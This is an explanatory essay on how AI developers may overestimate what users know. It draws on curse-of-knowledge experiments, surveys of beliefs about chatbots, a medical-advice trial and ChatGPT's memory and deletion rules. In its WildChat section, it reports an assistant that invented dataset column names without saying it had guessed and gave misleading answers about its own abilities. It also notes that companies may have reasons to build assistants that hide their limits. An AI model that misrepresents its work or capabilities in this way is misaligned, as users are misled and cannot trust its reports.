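# How AI developers misjudge what users notice and understand

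## What the curse of knowledge is and how it is measured

The curse of knowledge is the tendency of people who know something to overestimate how likely others are to know it too. Teachers overestimate what their students know, and people who have seen the answer to a puzzle underestimate how long others will need to find it. AI developers are open to the same error because much of their work involves guessing what strangers will notice and understand. A chatbot's designer, for example, has to guess whether users will notice a small label, what they will take a setting to mean, and whether they already know that the chatbot can state falsehoods confidently. The designer knows how the chatbot works and cannot easily set that knowledge aside to see the screen as a newcomer would.

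It is easy to confuse three claims: that users misunderstand a system, that its developers failed to predict this, and that the developers' own knowledge caused the failure. A survey of users can show the misunderstanding. Showing that developers failed to predict it also requires a record of what they expected. Showing that their knowledge was the reason requires some idea of what they would have expected without it, which hardly anyone has outside a laboratory. In a laboratory, an experimenter can easily get this by telling some predictors the answer, withholding it from the rest, and comparing the two groups' guesses.

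### The 1989 experiments

In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) named the bias, at the suggestion of the psychologist Robin Hogarth, and tested whether money, practice and competition would eliminate it. Economic models of the time assumed that a seller who knows everything a buyer knows, and more, can still work out exactly what the buyer thinks. This seems reasonable, since the seller would only have to set aside her extra knowledge.

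The experiment had two stages. In the first, 51 students at the Wharton business school acted as forecasters. They read investment reports on eight real but little-known companies. Each report gave the company's earnings through the 1970s and described its prospects. The forecasters then predicted each company's earnings per share for 1980, and received a dollar for every forecast within 10% of the true figure.

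Two months later the researchers gave the same reports, with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, to two groups of nine other Wharton students. These students traded an asset that paid the forecasters' average prediction, so anyone who let the true earnings influence her price would lose money. They also wrote down their guesses of that average, earning 25 cents for each guess within 10%. Separately, 32 University of Chicago business students who also knew the true earnings made the same guesses alone, without trading, for a dollar each. Only thirteen of them learned the right answer after each guess.

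Both prices and guesses fell between the forecasters' average and the true earnings. People who knew the outcome could not fully set it aside, even when this lost them money. For comparison, another 31 Chicago students guessed the forecasters' average without having seen the 1980 earnings, and their guesses varied but showed no bias in either direction. The task and the reports were the same, so knowing the outcome caused the other participants' bias toward the true earnings.

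Diamond Shamrock, one of the eight companies, shows how this might happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. Its report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and that the effect should be smaller the next year. A reader who knows the 1980 figure sees that line as an obvious clue and assumes any careful reader would have added the 30 cents back, even though someone who didn't know the figure would have no particular reason to pick that fact out from the others on the page.

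### The formula

Camerer and colleagues described the bias with a weighted average. In plain notation:

prediction = (1 − w) × what the uninformed think + w × what the informed know

The weight w measures the strength of the curse, from 0, where the predictor sets her private knowledge aside completely, to 1, where she predicts as if everyone knew what she knows. The market prices in the experiment were inconsistent with both extremes.

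The same formula works for estimates of how many people know a fact. Suppose a chatbot keeps a copy of every conversation, and 28% of its users and all of its developers know this. "What the uninformed think" becomes 28%, and "what the informed know" becomes 100%, the share a developer would expect if all users were like the developers. With w at 0.5, the formula predicts that the developers will estimate 0.5 × 28 + 0.5 × 100, or 64%. They would then believe that most users know about the copies and have little reason to add a notice.

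Two things follow from the arithmetic. The size of the error is w × (100 − the true share), so for a given w the mistake is worst for the facts that fewest users know. If 90% of users had known about the copies, the same developers would have predicted 95%, and nobody would have come to harm over five points. Also, anyone who wants to calculate w has to turn the formula round:

w = (prediction − true share) ÷ (100 − true share)

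Measuring the curse of knowledge requires both a prediction about users and a measurement of them. A team that never wrote down what it expected has no prediction to compare with the measurement.

### Why trading removed only half of the bias

In the 1989 data, the traders' guesses after trading showed about half as much bias as the guesses of students who worked alone, though the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Camerer and colleagues found that the less biased traders were more active. With the median trader in each ranking left out, the less biased half made 55.8% of the bids, offers and acceptances. Their activity pulled prices towards the correct value, and the others could learn something from the prices. Traders also seem to have had a fair idea of how good they were, since their later guesses of their own rank correlated well with their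 actual rank. The smaller bias didn't come from new facts about the forecasters, since trading revealed none before the final guesses, and it probably didn't come from traders going bankrupt and dropping out.

But the effect was weak, since 55.8% is only slightly more than half, and each company's asset traded for only two four-minute periods. The researchers thought that more periods might have reduced the bias further. A software company has nothing like this mechanism by default, because the colleague with the best sense of what users know does not automatically get more say in the design.

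Money and feedback alone had no visible effect on the bias. Students who learned the right answer after each guess were as biased overall as those who did not. But with groups of only 13 and 19, a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected, and a later experiment with clearer feedback did find some learning.

According to the paper's closing discussion, the curse makes expertise look more widely shared than it is, which reduces the apparent need to pass it on. This matters for product design because an expert affected by the curse explains badly and may also see no reason to explain at all.

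### Noticing, tapping and trivia

*Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (Loewenstein, Moore and Weber, 2006) is more relevant to labels on a screen than research on company earnings is. In the study, 66 business students predicted what other people would see. The students watched 20-second clips that alternated between two nearly identical pictures, with a brief white flash between them. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one of the two pictures. Changes like this are very hard to spot, a difficulty psychologists call change blindness, but they are obvious once somebody has pointed them out.

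Only 20% of students without a clue found the change. When students had no clue, they guessed on average that 30% of their uninformed classmates would find it. When their instructions gave away the change, they guessed 58%. Students could earn up to $10 for accurate guesses, so they had a reason to try. Each student did the task both with and without the clue, on different clips, so the difference cannot come from one group being more optimistic than another.

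The best-known demonstration comes from Newton's 1990 dissertation. *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, summarises the experiment. "Tappers" picked from a list of 25 well-known songs and tapped out the rhythm for a listener. They predicted that listeners would identify half of the songs, but listeners identified 3 out of 120. Tappers hear the melody in their heads as they tap, while listeners hear only knocking on a table. The study is mostly cited second-hand (even Loewenstein and colleagues cite it through a later work by other psychologists). These figures also do not include predictions by people who had not been told the song, so some of the tappers' optimism may have had nothing to do with knowing the tune.

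A 1999 study by Hinds came closer to a product designer's situation. According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, experts on a piece of telephone equipment were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would need to learn the basics. Both groups knew the product, so the experts' extra expertise was enough to make their predictions worse. This is a problem for any company that relies on its most senior engineer to judge whether the instructions are clear.

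The effect is much smaller with trivia questions. In *The “curse of knowledge” when predicting others’ knowledge*, Tullis and Feder (2022) had 131 students go through 40 general-knowledge questions three times. Each time, the students answered the questions, saw the correct answers, and estimated for each question what percentage of other students would know the answer without study. The actual percentage, measured in a separate sample of 100 students, averaged 44%. Over the three rounds, the participants' own scores rose from 43% to 88%, while their average overestimate of what others knew rose from 9 to 12 percentage points.

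In a further experiment, Tullis and Feder revealed the answers to a random half of the questions. The overestimate grew across rounds for that half but did not change for the other half, so the growth came from learning the answers, not from repetition. But when students no longer had to answer each question before estimating, extra rounds made no clear difference, even though the students were still learning the answers. Whether the answer was on the screen still affected the estimates. The curse seems to depend considerably on how the experimenter asks the question.

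### How large it is, and what causes it

Applying the rearranged formula to the published averages gives a rough w of 0.49 for Newton's tappers, 0.48 for the students with a clue about the pictures, and 0.2 for the trivia students. These are high estimates of the curse's effect because they attribute all of each overestimate to knowledge. In the picture experiment, students without a clue also guessed too high, at 30% when the true figure was 20%. Using 30% as the baseline lowers w for the students with a clue to about 0.40.

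The laboratory results therefore don't provide a single value of w that applies to a software company, and the type of task matters a great deal. Loewenstein and colleagues caution against generalising from their results because they chose problems that need an insight, where the solution looks obvious afterwards and people forget how hard it was to find. With trivia, knowing the answer can improve predictions about other people. Someone who reads a surprising answer realises that few people will have known it, and earlier work by Hoch and Loewenstein found that knowing the answers often helped people predict who would get such questions right.

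That finding is consistent with the trivia overestimates because the two concern different kinds of accuracy. Tullis and Feder separate calibration, which is whether the average estimate is too high or too low, from resolution, which is whether the predictor can tell the easy questions from the hard ones. In the experiment that revealed only half of the answers, seeing an answer improved resolution and worsened calibration. A developer could likewise know that fewer users understand the data settings than the delete button, but greatly overestimate how many understand each. Deciding whether a warning is needed requires good calibration, because the decision depends on how many users understand the feature.

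Researchers also disagree about the mechanism. Tullis and Feder found that the trivia students relied on their own experience less as the rounds went by, and that this reliance fell more steeply than the experience's usefulness did. This is nearly the opposite of what a common explanation predicts. If people could not suppress their own experience when imagining someone else's, the students should have relied on it too heavily, and more so as they learned. They relied on it less, but had nothing better to use. In the first round, struggling to remember a capital city is decent evidence that others will struggle too. By the third round, students remember the answer at once and no longer have that evidence.

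If this account holds for developers, telling them to imagine being a beginner will not help much, because they have nothing to base the imagining on. Tullis and Feder cite earlier studies consistent with this, in which explicit warnings about the bias, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and financial rewards all failed to remove it. Their own evidence is about students and trivia, though, and someone who has worked on a product for two years may have both problems.

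### People want the knowledge that misleads them

People who recognised the curse of knowledge in themselves could manage it more easily, because they could hand the prediction to somebody who knew less. In their experiments, Loewenstein and colleagues mainly tested whether people do this, and found that many do not.

In the picture task, each student got one clip and a sealed envelope that contained the clue. Nineteen of the 66 students (29%) gave up a 50-cent bonus to open it. They guessed that 55% of their uninformed classmates would see the change, and those who left the envelope shut guessed 35%. None of the nineteen earned anything from the guess, while the others earned $1.49 on average.

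Another experiment, with 166 students, was about hiring. Fourteen students had ten minutes to solve an insight puzzle, and only six succeeded. The fourteen averaged 422 seconds, counting each failure as the full ten minutes. Other students predicted how long a solver would need, about half of them with the solution in front of them. Both groups guessed too low on average, and those with the solution were further off, at 216 seconds compared with 281 for the rest. Another 53 students chose which kind of predictor their pay would depend on, and 33 (62%) picked someone who knew the solution.

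The 62% preference for informed predictors is only marginally different from chance in a sample of 53 people (p = 0.1). The evidence is stronger that the choosers expected informed predictors to earn more. On average, they expected informed predictors to earn $3.43 and uninformed ones $2.77, a difference that chance would rarely produce, but the informed predictors actually earned less. In a third experiment, 59 students picked a predictor in each of six rounds, and an informed one cost ten cents extra. They chose the informed predictor only 29% of the time.

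Students in that third experiment also learned from feedback. From the third round on, the researchers told them after each choice what percentage of people had seen the change. The share who paid for an informed predictor fell from 34% in the fourth round to 19% in the sixth. The students were learning whom to trust, which is a different skill from predicting well when you know the answer. Their feedback was also quick and gave them a plain number for exactly what was being predicted. Loewenstein and colleagues point out that most real tasks offer nothing so clear, and that writers and teachers struggle for years to explain what they know at the right level for people who don't know it.

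The paper applies the finding to who should design a product or write its manual. The people who know the product best may overestimate how easily others will understand it, and their colleagues may pick them for the job because of that knowledge.

### False consensus is a different error

The false consensus effect is the tendency to overestimate how many others share one's own preferences and reactions. It resembles the curse of knowledge, which concerns what others know rather than what they prefer. For example, a developer who knows that a chatbot keeps deleted conversations for a month may assume that users know it too, which is the curse of knowledge. If the developer finds the storage acceptable and assumes that users won't mind it either, that is false consensus, and users might be fully informed and still object.

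To test for the curse of knowledge, researchers compare the predictions of people who have a piece of information with those of people who lack it. To test for false consensus, they compare people with different preferences, who may all have the same information, and see whether each group overestimates its own size.

In practice, the curse of knowledge can be hard to separate from a consensus effect, in which people assume that others will see what they saw. In the picture experiment, 13 of the 66 students who were given no clue found the change by themselves. They guessed that 63% of others would find it too, although they had just done the search and might have been expected to know how hard it was. Their guess was slightly higher than that of the students who had received the answer in their instructions. Those who failed to find the change guessed 22%, which was very close to the truth.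 Loewenstein and colleagues note that a consensus effect would also produce this result. The 13 students had both the knowledge and the experience of succeeding, and the data don't show which of them drove the guess. Most developers are in the same position, since they know the product and use it daily without trouble.

### Four questions for real cases

The participants in the studies by Camerer, Loewenstein, Tullis and their co-authors were students at American universities, and none of the tasks involved an AI system. The experiments show that knowledge can distort predictions about other people. Judging whether it did so at a particular company requires the facts of that case, and four questions help to sort them.

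1. What did the developers know? The curse needs a gap in information. If a company was itself unaware of how its system would behave, its surprise at the users' reaction has some other cause.

2. What did they predict? The best evidence is a forecast written down before release. A design decision is weaker evidence, because a team may leave out a warning for reasons that have nothing to do with what it thinks users know. A statement made after the trouble started is weaker again. Hindsight bias, the tendency to exaggerate how predictable an event was once it has happened, affects developers who look back on a decision as much as it affects their critics.

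3. What did users do or understand? Behaviour and understanding can come apart. Someone may click past a notice that she understood perfectly well, or leave a setting alone without knowing that it exists.

4. What else could explain the gap? The developers may have been judging users' tastes by their own, or they may have been in a hurry. The company may have had a commercial reason to leave users in the dark, in which case its prediction could have been accurate all along. There is also plain optimism. In the picture experiment the students with the clue overshot the truth by 38 points, and students who knew nothing overshot it by 10. Only the remaining 28 points belong to the curse, and the researchers could work that out because they had asked people who did not have the answer. Companies seldom have such a group to ask, so the most that a real case can usually offer is an error that the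 curse would explain, alongside whatever else would explain it.

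## What people expect of a chatbot's answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. To answer a question, the model calculates how likely each word (or piece of a word) is to follow the conversation so far. The software adds one of the likely words to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training makes the text read like a helpful reply, but the model still produces it word by word. This procedure doesn't automatically check finished sentences against a store of facts. A hallucination, which is a false statement that the model presents as fact, therefore arises in the same way as a true statement and can sound just as confident.

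Many chatbots can now also search the web. The software runs a search and adds text from the pages it finds to the conversation, and the model writes its answer from this longer text, again word by word. The answer can draw on recent and specific sources, but the model can still misreport a page or attach the wrong link to a claim.

People who build chatbots know all this so well that they may forget it is specialist knowledge. They also know what a particular product can and cannot do, and what information it needs to answer well. Researchers have tested users on each of these things, but have rarely asked developers what they expected users to do.

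### A database, a script or a guess

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, surveyed 2,301 US adults with Tavern Research and published the full dataset. According to *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that analyses the data, 45% of people said that a chatbot responds to a question by looking up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it guesses which words should come next from patterns it has learned, compared with the 25% expected if people had picked at random from the four options. Another 21% thought it follows a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a human in the background writes each answer.

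Regular users did no better than anyone else, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. This is understandable, because a correct answer looks the same on the screen whether a program retrieved it or composed it. Most people (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that they learn to write from huge amounts of existing text, and a third thought programmers had written down rules for them.

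A language model can produce a fluent answer even if its training text contained nothing reliable on the subject. People who imagine a chatbot as a database may still take an answer as a sign that the information exists, because a database returns nothing when it has no entry for a question.

About half of the respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" refers to AI making things up. Users again did no better than non-users, at 49% compared with 52%, a gap well within the survey's margin of error. Of all respondents, 21% took the word literally and said that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% guessed that too many questions had overwhelmed it. Because the question tested knowledge of jargon, someone who has caught a chatbot inventing a restaurant but has never heard the term could easily get it wrong. The share of people who know that chatbots can state falsehoods may well be higher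 than 51%.

Other polls also suggest that people are warier of AI than their view of it as a database implies. In a Quinnipiac University poll (2026), 76% of Americans said they could trust AI-generated information only some of the time or hardly ever, although 51% said they use AI for research. But *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) found that 49% of people who use language models consider the models smarter than themselves. A person can distrust AI in general and still believe a particular answer, especially if she can't tell which answers are bad.

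All of this evidence is about users, and the developers' predictions are missing. The blog post's author admits to living in "something of a bubble", where people talk about hallucination rates as if everyone knew what they were. That might be how the curse of knowledge feels to someone who has it, but it isn't a forecast that can be compared with the 51%.

### Links that nobody opens

The survey can't show how people apply their beliefs about chatbots when they use one. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 students at King's College London use Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, inside the Edge web browser. The students had used other chatbots or voice assistants but not Copilot. They thought aloud as they looked up the health benefits and drawbacks of a cooking ingredient and planned a weekend trip to a city. The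 researchers then asked them why they thought Copilot had given those answers.

Most of them pictured a search engine that summarises its results. This was close to the truth. Copilot based its answers on results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and showed what it was searching for as it worked. Some of the 45% who chose the database in the Searchlight survey may have had a product like this in mind. If so, they were right that it looks things up, but wrong that it looks up an "exact answer".

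Thinking of Copilot as a search engine misled participants about its links. For factual questions, they trusted the citations attached to its answers, whatever website these led to, and in most cases felt no need to open them. One participant, who had asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, considered a link reliable because its address ended in ".org.uk" and it seemed to come from an NHS trust. When she opened it, the page was about "Sage & Thyme", a training course on talking to people in distress. She was confused, but still thought the answer was correct because it sounded logical.

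These participants already knew about hallucinations. Many also said they would check anything with real consequences, so they would have learned little from a line under the chat box warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. They lacked a reason to doubt this particular answer, and the citation encouraged them to trust it. When they talked about checking, they often meant using a search engine, which would take them back to the kind of source Copilot had already used.

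Participants also tended to blame themselves when Copilot failed to find what they wanted. They thought a more specific or better-worded prompt would have worked, although they disagreed about what made a good prompt. Some included as much detail as possible, while others kept their requests short because they believed Copilot missed details in long ones. They had learned these strategies through trial and error and from friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from the companies that make chatbots.

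Users who blame their own prompts for a bad answer have no reason to report a fault, so the developers may never hear about it. Feedback helped the students in Loewenstein and colleagues' experiments, but developers get very little of it from users who blame themselves.

The study is small, and its participants were mostly young women at one university using a GPT-4-era version of Copilot. It is therefore weak evidence of how common these ways of reasoning about citations are, though it is good evidence of how people reason about them. It also doesn't establish that Microsoft misjudged its users. The company may have added links because it expected people to open them, or because it expected them to make answers look trustworthy, which they did.

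### Requests for things the assistant cannot do

People can also be wrong about which tools a chatbot has. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that people had with a free chatbot between April 2023 and May 2024. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's models but could only read and write text, so it couldn't open web pages, run programs, accept files, or remember earlier conversations. Because the researchers knew these limits, they could tell when a user assumed it could do more.

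The researchers started with 11,429 English conversations that contained Python code. They used language models to flag likely cases, which people then reviewed. After the researchers removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 were left, and 450 of these contained at least one of eight kinds of mistaken request.

| What the request assumed | Conversations |
|---|---|
| The assistant can open web pages | 221 |
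| It can work out sums like a calculator | 85 |
| It can run code | 84 |
| It can produce images, plots or other non-text output | 62 |
| It remembers earlier conversations | 8 |
| It can use the person's own computer | 7 |
| It knows about developments after its training | 6 |
| It obeys a command to clear the session | 5 |

A wrong expectation matters most when the assistant doesn't correct it. The assistant explicitly said it lacked the ability in only about a quarter of the conversations in the web-page group, although O'Brien and colleagues think their automatic count missed some indirect statements. In the rest, it often produced something plausible. One user gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to read the file. The assistant couldn't open the link, so it invented column names, and the program crashed. When the user pasted in the error message, the assistant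 suggested checking whether the dataset had loaded correctly and whether the columns existed, but didn't mention that it had guessed the names.

In another conversation, a user shared links to two spreadsheets, and the assistant asked for them as attachments. The assistant said it couldn't process uploads only after the user asked how to attach a file. If a chatbot's answers about its own limits are unreliable, users can hardly learn those limits by asking it.

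The 450 conversations don't show how common such mistakes are, because the automatic screening may have missed some cases and some people may have been testing the assistant. O'Brien and colleagues call these potential misconceptions because a chat log records what a person asked for but not what they believed. Which requests count as mistakes has also changed. In 2023, OpenAI gave paying ChatGPT users a tool for running Python, and it later made the tool a default feature, so a request to run code could be a mistake on one website and sensible on another. The two websites might look almost identical, with a text box and a button, and a user who had learned what one could do would expect the same of the other.

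The study is even weaker evidence about developers, because nobody recorded what OpenAI or the researchers who ran WildChat to collect conversations expected its users to ask for. Developers may also have commercial reasons to build assistants that don't volunteer their limits. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, analysed 10,536 messages from 36 undergraduates and found that replies in which ChatGPT declined a task because of its limitations were associated with at least as much loss of engagement as outright errors. A company that understood its users well enough to notice this pattern might prefer an assistant that attempts every task. This second study is only correlational, though, and doesn't show that OpenAI or any other company made such a choice.

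### The medical-advice trial

A person can understand what a chatbot can do and still not give it the information it needs. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether language models help ordinary people work out what is wrong with them and what to do about it. The trial ran from August to October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK.

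Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about a person who falls ill at home or out with friends. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios included everyday details and medical history as well as symptoms. The doctors agreed on the best course of action for each, using a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen the scenarios, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

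Each participant read a scenario as though it were happening to them, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a web search or their own knowledge. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

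The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions to the models with no participant in between. The table shows how often a relevant condition came up at each stage.

| Share of cases with at least one relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's messages in the conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
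| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people who had a model. If about a third of the model users succeeded, a little under half of the control group did. Participants with a model chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was statistically indistinguishable from the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate how serious the situation was. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time on average, so even a perfect conversation would have left many people with the wrong advice.

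In the table, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average, compared with 95% when the model had the full scenario, a drop of about 26 points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, which means participants often left out a relevant condition that the model had mentioned.

To find out why, Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed, and only seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors deal with this by asking questions, since patients often can't tell which symptoms matter. The participants left things out even though a doctor had already written out their symptoms for them, an advantage real patients don't have.

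The models also made mistakes, so it would be unfair to blame every error on users. Two participants described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got advice from the model to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, a model's advice was to call both part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency line.

The later loss is simpler to explain, since participants were given a couple of illnesses that seemed plausible and no good way to choose between them. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.33 on average, of which 38.7% were on the list, so they chose barely better than someone picking from the models' suggestions at random. Some relied on cues that carry little information. One remarked that the AI had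 seemed "pretty confident".

The participants were not ill and earned £2.25 each, so they may have put in less effort than a worried patient would. But the same was true of the control group, so low effort can't easily explain why people with a model did worse at naming conditions. The scenarios also covered fairly common illnesses, and a model might be more useful for a rare one that a person wouldn't think to search for.

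### Test scores as predictions about users

Anyone who relies on a pre-release test score to decide that a product is ready is making a prediction about its users. Bean and colleagues therefore checked whether two common kinds of test would have predicted the results of their trial. They didn't ask anyone at OpenAI, Meta or Cohere, which made the three models, how well they expected the public to do.

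The researchers tested the models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, using the 236 questions that involved the conditions in their scenarios. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for human candidates, but their scores on the questions related to a scenario were largely unrelated to how well participants who used them did on it. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the related questions correctly, but fewer than 20% of the participants who used it got the scenario right.

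The other test replaced the participants with simulated users. One AI model received a scenario and played the patient, while another gave advice. Across 300 conversations, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time. A company that used these figures to predict how real people would do would have overestimated their success by at least 26 percentage points in naming a condition and 13 in choosing a course of action.

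The simulations' averages were too high, and a developer could not correct them by subtracting a fixed amount, because the size of the error varied between scenarios. Bean and colleagues tested whether the scenarios that were easier for the simulated patients were also easier for people. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point improvement among the simulated patients went with a ten-point improvement among real ones. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing a course of action, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. In the terms of the trivia experiments, the simulations had poor calibration and poor resolution. The simulated patients also agreed with each other far too often. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one.

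*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between what a patient first says and the orderly description a model needs the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases. An exam question skips history-taking because its writer already knows the diagnosis and has chosen which facts to include.

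This resembles the curse of knowledge in the Diamond Shamrock example. Somebody who writes a test case about a brain haemorrhage includes the suddenness of the headache because they know it is important. A patient might mention only that her head really hurts. A developer who judges a model by such cases is in effect judging how it would do if all its users were doctors. But the resemblance doesn't prove that companies use these tests because of the curse. The tests are also cheap and quick to run, and their scores are easy to compare between models. A team could use them for those reasons while knowing that real patients are different.

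### Newer health chatbots

The models in the trial are old, and newer ones score much higher on many tests. Bean and colleagues expected this, but thought it unclear whether higher scores would lead to better results for real users or only widen the gap between the two. The evidence from 2026 doesn't settle the question, partly because several of the new studies didn't include users.

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature that gives the public health guidance, including how urgently to see a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes how researchers tested the feature on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 different conditions, for 960 responses. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary, the feature recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. These included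 diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

But that figure depends on how the researchers asked. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports a partial replication with newer general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, but not ChatGPT Health. In one condition, the models had to choose from a fixed list of options. In another, they answered messages written as a patient might write them, with no instructions about the format of the answer. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 then sorted all the replies into the same categories. The format affected the results, so a developer can get a different picture of the same model by changing the form of the test, even before real people are involved.

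*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) comes closest to testing a remedy for the missing information. Researchers offered 5,960 US adults who used Google's health app either a plain chatbot or one of two versions of an assistant that led them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated conversations with the structured assistants as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's circumstances than those with the plain chatbot, and about equally safe. Users of the structured assistants also more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask.

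This fits the idea that an assistant should share with the patient the work of finding out what matters. But preparing for an appointment is easier than deciding whether to call an ambulance, and participants could feel prepared without understanding what was wrong with them. The study didn't test that understanding, which is where people in Bean and colleagues' trial did worst.

### When experts put their predictions on record

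Surveys that compare experts with the public rarely ask the experts to predict the public's answers. MITRE's *Harris AI Poll*, for example, asked both the American public and technology experts whether they were concerned about faked images and whether AI needed regulation. The answers can show that the two groups disagree, but not whether either group knows what the other thinks. An expert who isn't worried about AI may still know that most people are.

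In April 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,000 Americans five questions about AI, including how often they used it and what for. The next day, at an AI industry conference, it informally asked two talk-show guests, an investor and a technology journalist, to guess the results (YouGov, 2026). Comparing predictions with survey answers is the right approach, but two people are too few to represent any group, neither was there as a developer, and how often people use AI is a different matter from what they understand about it.

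Some evidence suggests that technical people would misjudge how users react to a chatbot if they went by their own reactions. Ammari and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro of how people respond when ChatGPT produces nonsense. People with a background in computer science, or a lot of experience with language models, treated the nonsense as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had produced it of its own accord, and found it uncanny or frightening. A developer who would dismiss a strange answer as an error, and expects users to do the same, is likely to be wrong about novices, but the study didn't ask any developers what they expected.

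*From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), a study of writing assistants, comes closer because the researchers wrote down what they expected users to do and turned out to be wrong. The study tested whether people supervise an AI system better when they understand how it works. The participants were 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools. Some watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched one that also explained how it worked. They then wrote a cover letter while the assistant suggested sentences, some of which contained spelling and grammar mistakes that the researchers had added deliberately.

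Participants who saw the explanation understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors than the other group's, and they tended to accept more of the faulty suggestions. The researchers had predicted fewer of both. That was a reasonable expectation, and the Searchlight results might encourage the same hope, since the obvious response to a public that imagines a database is to explain what really happens. Rismani and colleagues think that understanding the system may have made people trust it too much.

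Here a team of specialists made a specific prediction about users of an AI system and got the direction of the effect wrong. They were academic and industry researchers studying an assistant they had modified, and their position was similar to that of a company about to release one. It is much harder to say that their own knowledge misled them, because earlier research on other systems and their own pilot study had both pointed the same way as their prediction. In the pilot, faulty suggestions made up 11% of those accepted by people who had seen the explanation and 22% of those accepted by the rest. But only eight people took part, so one or two careless writers would be enough to produce the difference.

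## What a chatbot remembers and what its maker keeps

Chatbots give better advice to people who describe their situation fully, but the details that people type can end up in several places. A user might call any of them the chatbot's memory. The people who build the chatbot distinguish at least five:

1. the text that the model can see in the current chat
2. saved facts about the user
3. material that the software finds in the user's past chats
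4. the company's stored copy of each chat
5. later models that the company trains on chats

Each of these follows its own rules, so "the chatbot forgets what you tell it" can be true of one and false of another.

### One sentence in five places

Suppose a woman asks ChatGPT for holiday ideas and types, "I have epilepsy, so I can't drive." Her message doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output, which stay fixed during ordinary use. But the software sends the model the conversation so far with each new message, so ten messages later the model can still avoid suggesting a road trip. In a very long chat, her sentence may no longer fit in the context window, the amount of text the model can process at once.

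ChatGPT may also save that she has epilepsy. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company stores saved memories separately from the chats they came from. When she asks about jobs a month later, the software can add the saved fact to the model's input, and the model may leave out jobs that involve driving.

ChatGPT can also draw on her old chats without having saved any fact from them, and what it uses changes as it updates what it treats as useful. An older version of the memory feature keeps a list of separate items, which is fairly easy to check. A newer version keeps rewriting a broader summary, which she can read and correct, but the summary leaves out some of what ChatGPT can use.

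OpenAI stores the chat itself whether or not any of this happens. The chat stays in her history if she turns memory off, and ChatGPT may form new memories from it if she turns memory back on.

Finally, if a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on, OpenAI may use her chats and the remembered information to train later models. Training does change the weights, but it doesn't create an entry for her that someone could look up and erase. However, models sometimes memorise passages of their training text and can reproduce them for other people.

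Now suppose she regrets the sentence and deletes the chat. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* covers the stored copy, and the memory page covers most of the rest. As of autumn 2026, this is what happens:

| Where the sentence is | After she deletes the chat |
|---|---|
| The current chat | She can't reopen the chat, so the model no longer gets the sentence from it |
| Saved memories | A saved memory can survive until she deletes it separately |
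| Past chats and the memory summary | The chat stops being a source, but updates take time and the summary may need its own correction |
| OpenAI's stored copy | It leaves her account at once, and OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions |
| A model already trained on the chat | Nothing changes |

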